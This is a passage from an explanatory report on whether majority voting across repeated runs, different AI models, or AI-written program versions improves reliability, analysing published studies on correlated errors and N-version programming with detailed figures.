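Voting usually raises average accuracy. *Best-of-∞* (2025) found that accuracy increased with the number of votes across its datasets, with a few exceptions. The size of the gain varies widely across results from Bay and Yearick and two other studies. Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, and Ku's *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test.

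| Model and test | Votes | One run | Vote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition mathematics | 256 | 27% | 45% | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3-8B, grade-school mathematics | Up to 10,000 | 77% | 87% | Bay and Yearick |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 34.2% | 36.9% | Bahuguna |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 27.3% | 31.3% | Bahuguna |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, law school test | 5 | 58.7% | 62.6% | Ku |
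| GPT-5, law school test | 5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | Ku |

The largest gain in the table, 18 percentage points, came from a weak model whose errors were scattered. Even for that model, accuracy leveled off after about 64 votes. At least one of the 256 runs was right on 88% of the problems, so the model often produced a correct answer that the vote did not return.

GPT-5 is the best comparison with the Six Sigma argument because its single-run error rate was already low. Voting reduced its wrong answers from 28 to 10 out of 1,037, whereas independent errors would have left 0.2 on average. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, since GPT-5 scored 98.8% with single runs in another part of the same study. Ku reports that when the strongest models were wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five runs, so voting could not correct it.

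Bahuguna found that 64 votes lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. For example, voting can take away at most 20 points when a model is right 20% of the time but favors a wrong answer, while it can add up to 60 when the model is right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered. For someone who asks each question once, the average matters more than the number of questions that got worse. But on the 151 questions Bahuguna set aside for confirmation, Qwen's average did not improve.

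In Althoubi's study, eight votes removed about a quarter of the errors on a mathematics test, whether or not the models used reasoning. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, using seven methods on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations improved significantly on a plain vote.

A better way of choosing among the runs could outperform majority voting, but only when at least one run is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), votes over 16 responses from three models were right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared somewhere among the responses 87.7% of the time. Even a perfect method of choosing could therefore correct only 43% of the wrong votes.

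*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports the most impressive success. The system breaks a long task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors at each one. It also discards outputs whose structure suggests a higher risk of error, particularly of correlated errors. If every step had a 1% chance of failure on each run, seven votes per step would leave an expected 0.3 errors in a million steps. But if the model favored a wrong answer on one step in 1,000, about 1,000 steps would go wrong, and adding votes would not help. The exponential argument can therefore work very well for a task with no such steps. Splitting up a task may remove them, but someone has to check that it did.

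### Agreement is weak evidence

The same problem arises when a system uses agreement between runs to decide which answers to trust. In Ding's data, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer in 77% of the GPQA Diamond cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Some questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, so the true error rate could be somewhat lower. Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, where 36% of high-agreement answers were wrong.

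Part of the agreement did not depend on the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of them. Shuffling the options before each run might therefore spread some errors across different answers and keep them from winning the vote. Rewording the question does not reliably remove errors, however. In a study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, cited by Bahuguna, 60% of the errors persisted across at least 80% of the reworded versions.

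Agreement between runs is more useful for saving money. Ding calculated that stopping once they reached a consensus would cut the average number of runs from 50 to about 20 without increasing the error rate.

### Voting on outputs that are not identical

It can be hard to tell whether two outputs give the same answer, even on a multiple-choice test. Before Althoubi removed responses that matched no option, one model appeared to have given 20 different answers to questions with four options.

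For free text, the Six Sigma system turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups outputs whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.85 and counts each group as one answer, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" can count as the same amount. But two contract summaries with opposite meanings may have very similar embeddings if they differ only in the word "not." A stricter threshold can split votes for the same answer. If three runs give the right answer in different words and two give the same wrong answer in identical words, the wrong answer can win with two votes against one for each wording of the right answer.

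A language model then chooses the best output from the winning group. That choice comes after the vote, so it limits the system's reliability just as a single hardware voter does.

Even perfect matching would not reveal an error that every run shares. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that has the same meaning in all 15 sampled runs and in the model's answer at temperature zero. Althoubi reports that one detector in that study, which looks for variation in meaning between runs, scored 0.88 on other errors but only 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

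Perception systems have a similar difficulty. Two runs of a camera-based detector may both find a pedestrian but place the outline a few pixels apart or report different confidence. A conventional voter that requires identical bits would treat this as a fault. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes judging whether the outputs mean the same thing, for example by checking whether confidence is above a threshold. However, the consistent comparison problem returns when confidence is close to the threshold.

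The same paper proposes slightly changing each copy's input, such as by adding random noise to the image. The copies can then make different mistakes while still protecting against hardware faults. This could help with a pedestrian whom the model almost recognizes, because the noise may change the result in some copies. It is much less likely to help with an object that the model never learned to recognize.

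## Programs written by different AI models

Developers can also use programs written by AI models as channels. Once written, each program is an ordinary version that always gives the same answer to the same input, so researchers can test it exactly as Knight and Leveson tested their students' programs. AI-written versions are cheap to produce.

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to generate varied versions of a program with language models. The tool prompts a language model to rewrite a C function in different ways, in C or in Go. It keeps a variant only if a separate program can prove that it always gives the same output as the original. From 30 functions in cryptography and multimedia software, the tool produced 234 such variants, and 126 still differed from one another after compilation.

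The variants protect against mistakes in the compiler, much as the three compilers do on the Boeing 777. In one example, a widely used compiler turned a correct program into one that printed −1 instead of −3. But because each variant is proved equivalent to the original function, it keeps any design fault in that function. To find out whether different models make different design faults, researchers have to have each model write its program from the specification.

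### Repeating the Knight–Leveson experiment

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues had AI models write programs to the Launch Interceptor specification, which Knight and Leveson had given to their students. They used 23 models through five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), which let a model write files, run its code and correct it. Each model wrote one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 combinations of tool, model and language. The models received the original specification, 15 sample inputs with their outputs, the function for comparing numbers and a short instruction that suggested no algorithm.

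Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave wrong outputs. All six attempts with Cursor passed, compared with eight of 15 with Gemini. Python had the highest pass rate of the three languages and Pascal the lowest.

Ron and colleagues then ran all 48 versions on one million random inputs and counted failures as Knight and Leveson had. Most versions were very reliable, and 27 never failed, but the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The difference is 29 standard deviations, which practically rules out chance.

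Using different tools did little to make the versions fail on different inputs. Among the 21 versions that failed at all, 55% of the pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of the pairs from the same tool. Using different languages did not help much either, since 55% of those pairs also matched exactly. The tools correspond only roughly to training families, because OpenCode ran both Qwen models and Google's Gemma, but the same failures clearly appeared in programs from several families.

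### The wrong circle

Most of these shared failures came from one geometry mistake, which affected two of the 15 conditions. Condition 9 is met if three points, chosen at set intervals along the radar track, are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 also requires three points that do fit inside a second circle. To test either condition, a program needs to find the smallest circle that encloses all three points, but many versions calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

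The two circles are identical unless the triangle has an angle greater than 90 degrees. In that case, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 6, the points fit, but a version with this mistake reports that they do not.

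The mistake is easy to miss in testing. Condition 9 is true if any set of three points is too spread out, so a wrong answer about one set does not change the result when another set really is too spread out. In most of the affected versions, the mistake caused 419 failures in a million inputs, so an acceptance test of 200 inputs had only about an 8% chance of catching it.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but that explanation seems wrong for this error. The question of whether three points fit inside a circle is clear, and most versions answered it correctly. Knight and Leveson attributed a fault shared by some of their students' programs to a poor understanding of geometry, which describes this error better.

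A rarer fault, in two conditions about angles, more plausibly came from the specification, which did not make clear whether a program should measure the angle on the inside or the long way around. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers near a limit, which is another case of the consistent comparison problem.

Versions with the same failures may still contain slightly different mistakes. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reran two programs from a slightly different collection that Ron and colleagues had supplied. Both had failed 421 times on the original inputs. On four of five new sets of a million inputs, their totals differed by one or two failures. Their mistakes were therefore not exactly the same, although the difference would hardly affect a vote.

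### Why voting helped only threefold

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three versions and calculated how often a majority in each group would fail. The average version failed on 387 inputs per million and the average trio on 131, so voting reduced failures about threefold. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average trio would have failed on about 0.3 inputs per million, a reduction of more than 1,000-fold. This last figure is not in the paper, but it and the other calculations in this discussion of the vote follow from the published counts.

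The published counts fit a simple pattern. Eighteen versions failed on the same 419 inputs, and two other versions shared ten failures. A trio fails on the 419 inputs if it contains at least two of the 18 versions. There are 4,590 trios with exactly two of them and 816 with three, which makes 5,406. Another 46 trios contain both of the versions that shared ten failures. The average number of failures per trio is then

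(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 ≈ 130.99

This is exactly the average in the paper. The pattern also leaves 11,844 trios that never fail, as the paper reports. More than 99.9% of the failures that remained after voting therefore came from the 419 inputs on which the circle mistake mattered.

Voting helped little on those inputs, where 37.5% of the versions and 31% of the trios failed. Most of the improvement came from outvoting the worst version, which produced more than half of all the failures. Without that version, the average version fails on 173 inputs per million and the average trio on 123, so voting reduces failures by a factor of only 1.4.

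Voting among five versions would have lowered the average only to about 111 failures per million. A vote among all 48 would have been right every time, because no more than 18 versions failed on any one input. But if 25 versions, a majority, had contained the circle mistake, the full vote would have failed on all 419 inputs.

Shape of Code examines whether the AI-written programs would stop failing together if someone corrected a few mistakes. If correcting the circle mistake removed those 419 failures from all 18 versions and caused no new ones, the average trio would fail on about 0.03 inputs per million. This is close to what independence would predict for the corrected versions, but the match is partly luck. Two versions would still share all ten of their failures, and the worst version would share none of its failures, although independence would predict that it shared about ten.

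### Comparing the human and AI versions

The AI versions were individually better than Knight and Leveson's human-written ones, but voting improved them only threefold, compared with about 18-fold for the human versions.

| | 27 human versions | 48 AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million, average version | About 700 | 387 |
| Failures per million, average majority of three | About 40 | 131 |
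| Inputs per million on which both versions in an average pair fail | 13 | 57 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Most versions failing on one input | 8 | 18 |

The AI versions seem closer to independent than the human versions, however, when measured by coincident failures. These were 3.7 times the expected number for the AI versions and ten times the expected number for the human versions.

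The AI ratio is so low partly because one very poor version accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without that version, the expected number falls to 31 but the observed number stays at 429, so the ratio rises from 3.7 to about 14. This cannot fully explain the difference between the AI and human ratios, because the human experiment also had a very poor version, with 9,656 failures.

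A more important reason is that the test counts each input once, however many versions fail on it, so eighteen AI versions failing together count the same as two human versions. Counting pairs of versions avoids this problem. The average AI pair failed together about 550 times as often as it would have if failures were independent, compared with about 35 times for the average human pair. By this measure the AI versions were much less independent, which agrees with the voting results.

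Several differences between the experiments limit the comparison:

- **Inputs.** Ron and colleagues placed the radar points evenly at random within a square. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) found that placing them closer together could raise the failure rate of some programs to 3.9 times its original level. A new random seed changed the number of failures by only 10% to 20%.
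- **Acceptance tests.** The Shape of Code notes that AI programs that failed the acceptance test had no chance to be corrected. It also suggests that the human failure rate was high because the programmers were students.
- **Reference programs.** Knight and Leveson's had passed several million earlier tests. The 2026 reference was a new Python program checked with 82 tests.
- **Prior exposure.** The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it, or discussions of its difficulties, during training.

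Each combination of tool, model and language also produced only one program. Another run might produce the circle mistake in ten versions or in 25, which would change the value of voting considerably. Codex's 11 accepted versions, for instance, had no failures, but the collection that Shape of Code tested included Codex programs that did fail. The comparison shows that AI versions can be more alike in their failures than human versions, but not that they usually are.

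### A test on 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers used three kinds of prompt and collected five programs for each combination of model, language, prompt and problem.

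The researchers selected the problems from a collection of 1,651 that already had AI-written solutions. They removed 824 as too hard, because fewer than half of the solutions passed even a third of the tests, and 342 as too easy, because more than half of the solutions passed nearly all the tests. They also removed 255 with short reference solutions and six that allowed several correct outputs. This selection is sensible for studying shared failures, since programs that all pass or all fail reveal little about diversity. But the results therefore describe problems of medium difficulty for the models, not everyday programming.

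The researchers also discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, which removed about 41% of them. They then measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved. In this study, reliability is the share of cases in which a program, or a group of programs voting together, passes every test for a problem. Redundancy effectiveness is

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability predicted by independence − average reliability of its members)

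Suppose three programs have an average reliability of 0.88. If they failed independently, their majority vote would have a predicted reliability of 0.93, but its actual reliability is 0.90. The vote has gained 0.02 out of a possible 0.05, so its effectiveness is 0.4. The researchers calculate the predicted reliability from the share of tests that each program passes. They work out the probability that a majority passes one test, then use it to calculate the probability that a majority passes all of them.

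| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the most difference, using different languages made some, and using different prompts made hardly any, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Overall, voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and to 0.91 with five. The 0.88 starting figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other counts, which imply that only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests were fully correct.

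An effectiveness of 0.43 may sound better than it is. If two of the three programs are perfect, the vote is always right, so its effectiveness is 1. The average for trios with two or more faulty programs must therefore be below 0.43. The measure also makes voting look better than a ratio of failure rates does. In the Launch Interceptor experiment, voting achieved about two-thirds of the possible reduction in failures per input, yet the trios still failed more than 400 times as often as independence would predict.

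Nogueira and colleagues also scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations their shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Part of this increase comes from having more edge cases than ordinary tests. Two programs that fail on exactly the same tests get the highest possible score, √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. This is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the average of 20.6 edge cases. Dividing the average scores by these maximums gives correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77. This adjustment, which the paper does not make, suggests that edge cases raise the correlation only moderately.

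The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake. They used overall properties of a grid, such as its size, to determine whether certain values in it were connected, when the answer depended on the positions of those values. In a talk about this research, *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*, Campos (2026) warned of an "illusion of diversity". The warning is fair for anyone who wants to understand the models' reasoning, but a vote can still correct the errors if the shared mistake makes the programs fail on different inputs.

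The study did not include the largest models available, and the contest problems may have been in the models' training data. The researchers argue that memorized solutions would mostly be correct and so would not create shared failures. They found that the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

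### Better results for pairs

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* reports more favorable results. It compares AI-written programs with old human solutions to three contest problems from the website that van der Meulen used. Fourteen models wrote the AI programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal. The study counts a pair of programs as failing only when both fail, so its results are not directly comparable with those for majority votes.

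Adding a second program reduced failures more for AI pairs than for human pairs in some comparisons and less in others. On the first problem, with an average failure probability of one in 10,000, the reduction was about 170-fold for human pairs, 3,300-fold for AI pairs and 6,300-fold for mixed pairs of one human program and one AI program. On another problem, with a failure probability of one in 100,000, the reductions were about 210-fold for human pairs, 120-fold for AI pairs and 410-fold for mixed pairs. In some groups, mixed pairs failed less often than they would have if their programs had failed independently.

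These factors are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. The researchers lowered average failure probabilities by removing the least reliable programs, which left groups made up mostly of perfect ones. If one program in 2,000 is faulty, and every faulty program fails on the same one of 5,000 inputs, the average failure probability is one in ten million. A random pair fails 2,000 times less often than a single program, even though all the faulty programs fail together. The improvement comes entirely from the small chance of drawing two faulty programs. The researchers warn that a single type of fault can dominate the most reliable groups.

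In the Launch Interceptor experiment, by contrast, more than a third of the versions contained the main fault, so a second or third version was quite likely to contain it too. The share of versions that contain a mistake therefore matters as much as how often the mistake causes a failure.

The choice of language seemed more important here than in the other two studies. On the first problem, pairing AI-written C++ and Java programs with an average failure probability of one in 20,000 improved reliability about 44,000-fold, compared with 4,800-fold for pairs drawn from the whole AI collection. This result may not hold for larger programs or other problems. Raising the temperature made the AI programs' failures less similar on two of the three problems, but on one of these it roughly halved the number of usable programs.

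On the third problem, most of the AI programs failed in similar ways. On 98 of the 99 inputs, more than a fifth of the commercial models' programs failed. The researchers suspect the programs missed a detail of the required output format, although their calculations may have been correct. Human programmers had much less trouble with these inputs, which helps explain why mixed pairs worked well. However, all the human programs predate AI coding assistants, and Campos asked in his talk how many purely human solutions people still write.

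### Whether cheap versions are worth using

Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with coding agents a "useful engineering strategy" even though the versions do not fail independently. They point out that 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. No trio failed more than 419 times, while the worst single version failed 10,469 times. Voting therefore protected well against accidentally choosing a very bad program.

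More testing would give much of the same protection. A version that fails on 1% of inputs was lucky to pass the 200 acceptance tests and would almost certainly fail at least one of another 1,000. Comparing the versions before release would also have revealed the circle mistake, because 18 versions disagreed with the other 30 on the 419 inputs. Correcting that mistake would have helped far more than relying on a voter to handle it.

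Choosing a better model may also help more than voting. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the strongest model, GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.98, while the best pair of models reached 0.97. Hatton's case for three ordinary versions over one excellent one is weaker when a stronger model costs little more.

Some safety engineers doubted the approach before either study appeared. In June 2026, under the title *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, they discussed an earlier project that had used AI to implement one specification in five languages. Thomas (2026) suggested that different language models might share weaknesses, just as people taught in similar ways make similar mistakes. He wanted more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety systems that must be highly dependable. Tockey (2026) argued that models trained on human code would repeat its common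 defects. He thought it was more important to ask how to write specifications that lead to correct code, whether a person or a model writes the code.

Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, replied that different models and languages should share fewer mistakes. He suggested combining Chinese and American models because their training texts come from different cultures. Later results support using different models, but not choosing them by country. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, one of the most correlated pairs combined an American model, Claude 3 Haiku, with a Chinese one, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came from two American companies.

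## Voting among models from different training families

AI models can also serve as channels directly, answering inputs themselves instead of writing programs to do so. A developer sends every input to several models while the system is running, and a voter chooses among their answers. Repeated runs of one model share everything it has learned, whereas models from different families may differ in training data, design and tuning. However, different families still share many of their mistakes, and a vote among them seldom does much better than the best model in the group.

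### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions.

When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have given 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. These baselines assume that all wrong options are equally plausible. If no model ever chose one of the three wrong options, random choice between the other two would give 50%, so some of the agreement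 may come from the questions rather than the models.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. On Hugging Face, when two models with different developers and different base architectures were both wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture added about 8. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, but agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer who picks the best model from each company therefore gets models whose remaining errors are especially alike.

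A few pairs of models made matching errors for no obvious reason. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Shared mistakes also weaken a system in which one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, this inflated the scores of less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the first model had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same developer as the first.

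### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often two models are wrong at the same time, which agreement on wrong answers does not show. The study used nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

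The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. If two models both have error rate p and their errors have correlation φ, they fail together with probability

P(both fail) = p² + φp(1 − p)

The models in this test were wrong on about 32% of items. Two of them would therefore fail together on about 19% of items, compared with 10% if they were independent. The same correlation would matter more for better models. Two models with error rates of 1% would fail together on 0.4% of items instead of 0.01%, or 40 times as often.

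Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey sampling, where k is the number of models:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The formula compares how much the average vote varies, so it does not mean that the panel is as accurate as two independent models. It does show how quickly adding models stops helping. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

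Choosing different families made little difference. The two same-company pairs had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the other pairs. The three highest correlations were between models from different companies, and the highest was 0.60, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9.

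Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers, because the annotators often disagreed with one another and a model that gives a reasonable minority answer counts as wrong. But the effective number of votes was still only 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Kohli calculates that differences in difficulty explain only 7% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy, but that calculation measures difficulty by how much people disagreed. An item that is clear to people can still be hard for most models, and in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, difficulty for the models is what makes them fail together.

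*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that family mattered more among 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, and the whole set was worth about 2.9 votes. Family may have mattered more here because the set included close relatives, such as three versions of one Qwen model with different fine-tuning.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports an even lower figure of 1.6 votes for five models. But it compares the models' outputs rather than their errors, so agreement on right answers also counts as dependence, and five perfect models would count as one vote.

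### Correlated forecasts

A high correlation can also come from how researchers define an error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single noisy forecaster, and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

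Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The outcome is the same for all three models, so it pushes their errors in the same direction. If 30% of events happen and two forecasters choose probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will have a correlation of 0.84 even though their forecasts are unrelated. The reported correlations alone therefore do not show that the models reason alike.

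The average errors are better evidence. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

### The vote and the best model

A vote usually beats the average member of a panel, but a developer who doesn't use voting would choose the best model, not an average one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The table compares this result with those of Kohli and Bugaud.

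| Test | Models | Vote | Best model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | Manrique and colleagues |
| Sentence pairs, main test | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | Kohli |
| Sentence pairs, second source | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | Kohli |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | Kohli |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | Kohli |
| Questions about images (VQAv2) | 17 | 86.7% | 86.3% | Bugaud |
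| Questions about images (GQA) | 17 | 64.0% | 64.3% | Bugaud |

Bugaud gave more accurate models more weight in the vote, while the others counted every model equally. The comparison slightly favors the best model, because the researchers identified it using the same questions on which they compared it with the vote. Even so, the vote was never more than half a point ahead of the best model. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found that no combination of models beat the best one with AI-written programs.

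In the legal test, the average model was right on 74.6% of questions, so the vote removed many errors. The vote would have ranked fifth among the 15 models. If the models had failed independently, however, a majority would have been right on about 98% of questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Random choice would have produced this agreement at least a third of the time, and possibly more depending on how the researchers counted. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those the vote got wrong.

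Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The groups reflected ability more than company, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their measure counts agreement on right answers too, so this is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never err on the same question.

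Giving each family a single vote does not solve the problem. On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right but the ordinary vote was wrong. Bugaud first combined the answers within each family and then let the families vote, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. This corrected about a quarter of these cases. But it can give weak families more influence than in an ordinary vote, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the easier questions that made up almost half the test. Bugaud's figures imply that overall accuracy hardly changed.

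Votes can beat the best model when the system learns which answers to trust. Bugaud trained a small program on questions with known answers, using features such as how many families supported an answer and how accurate its supporters were. It reached 66.5% on GQA, about two points above the best model. Kohli tried simpler methods, weighting models by their accuracy or estimating their error rates from the pattern of votes, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote among models with independent errors.

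Voting among different models can also help when they are about equally accurate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared three answers from the best model with one answer from each of three models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, and the mixed group was about 2.7 points more accurate on average. But across all 455 possible trios from 15 models of unequal quality, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard test. Adding a model from another family can therefore help more than running the same model again, provided the new model is not much worse.

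### Three models reading chemical hazard pages

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied triple modular redundancy to a system that looks up the official hazards of chemicals. One AI agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns it into images, and a third reads the hazard codes from the images. The researchers replaced the third agent with three models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that companies can run on their own computers. A voter keeps each code that at least two models report.

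Their calculation includes two things that the textbook formula leaves out. The first is a voter that can fail. If the voter fails with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability F, then

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v)F

As with a single voter in hardware, the system can never fail less often than v.

The second is a *common-cause fraction*, γ, the share of the strongest model's failures that come from a cause affecting all three models. If the strongest model fails with probability a, the common cause occurs with probability γa and makes the whole system fail. The calculation treats the models' remaining failures as independent.

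A simplified example shows why the vote can lose to its best member. Suppose the three models fail on 2%, 10% and 40% of inputs, the voter is perfect, and all failures are independent. Writing a, b and c for the three probabilities,

F = ab + ac + bc − 2abc = 0.002 + 0.008 + 0.04 − 0.0016 = 0.0484

The vote fails on 4.8% of inputs, which is much better than the two weaker models but more than twice as bad as the strongest. Most of the failures come from the term bc, where the two weaker models fail together and outvote the strongest. The vote improves on the strongest model only if

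a > bc / (bc + (1 − b)(1 − c))

Here the right-hand side is about 0.069, so even if the models failed independently, voting with the other two could improve on the strongest model only if that model failed on more than 6.9% of inputs.

The common-cause fraction γ has little effect in this example. Raising it from 0 to 1 increases the system's failure probability only from 4.8% to 5.1%, because γ applies only to the strongest model's failures, which are rare. It cannot represent a cause that affects just the two weaker models. If the 40% model failed whenever the 10% model did, the vote would fail on at least 10% of inputs, about twice the calculated figure. The voter's reliability has a larger effect than γ. If the voter has a 5% chance of failing, the system fails on 9.6% of inputs, which is hardly better than the 10% model alone.

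The researchers ran each model ten times on each of nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. They used saved copies of the web pages and counted a run as correct only if the model listed exactly the official codes. Server errors removed three of the 270 runs.

| | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
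| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The ranges show how the estimates change with different starting assumptions about the models' reliability. The estimates also assume that 80% of the substances the system handles in use have two or more hazard codes. The calculation for the vote includes a voter failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which the researchers chose without measuring.

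The vote was clearly more reliable than Qwen and Gemini, but not clearly more reliable than GPT-5-mini. It masked 36 of the 37 failures by single models. In the remaining case, a call to Gemini had failed with a server error, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them omitted a code. The network used for the calculation did not include this fallback, so the voter's rule for a missing answer needed as much testing as the models.

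Nine substances are far too few to show whether the models fail independently. Among the seven substances with several codes, Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, though about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. This is weak evidence that they fail on different inputs, because all seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all 30 of Qwen's came from three others. If each model's difficult substances were chosen at random from the seven, the probability of no overlap would be 4/7, or 57%. If they had overlapped, the vote could have failed as many as seven times.

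The estimated ranges have the same weakness, because ten runs on one page count as ten separate tests. When the researchers counted each substance only once, the range was 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the calculated vote, so the data cannot show which is better. Testing more substances would help much more than adding runs.

### Questions that every model misses

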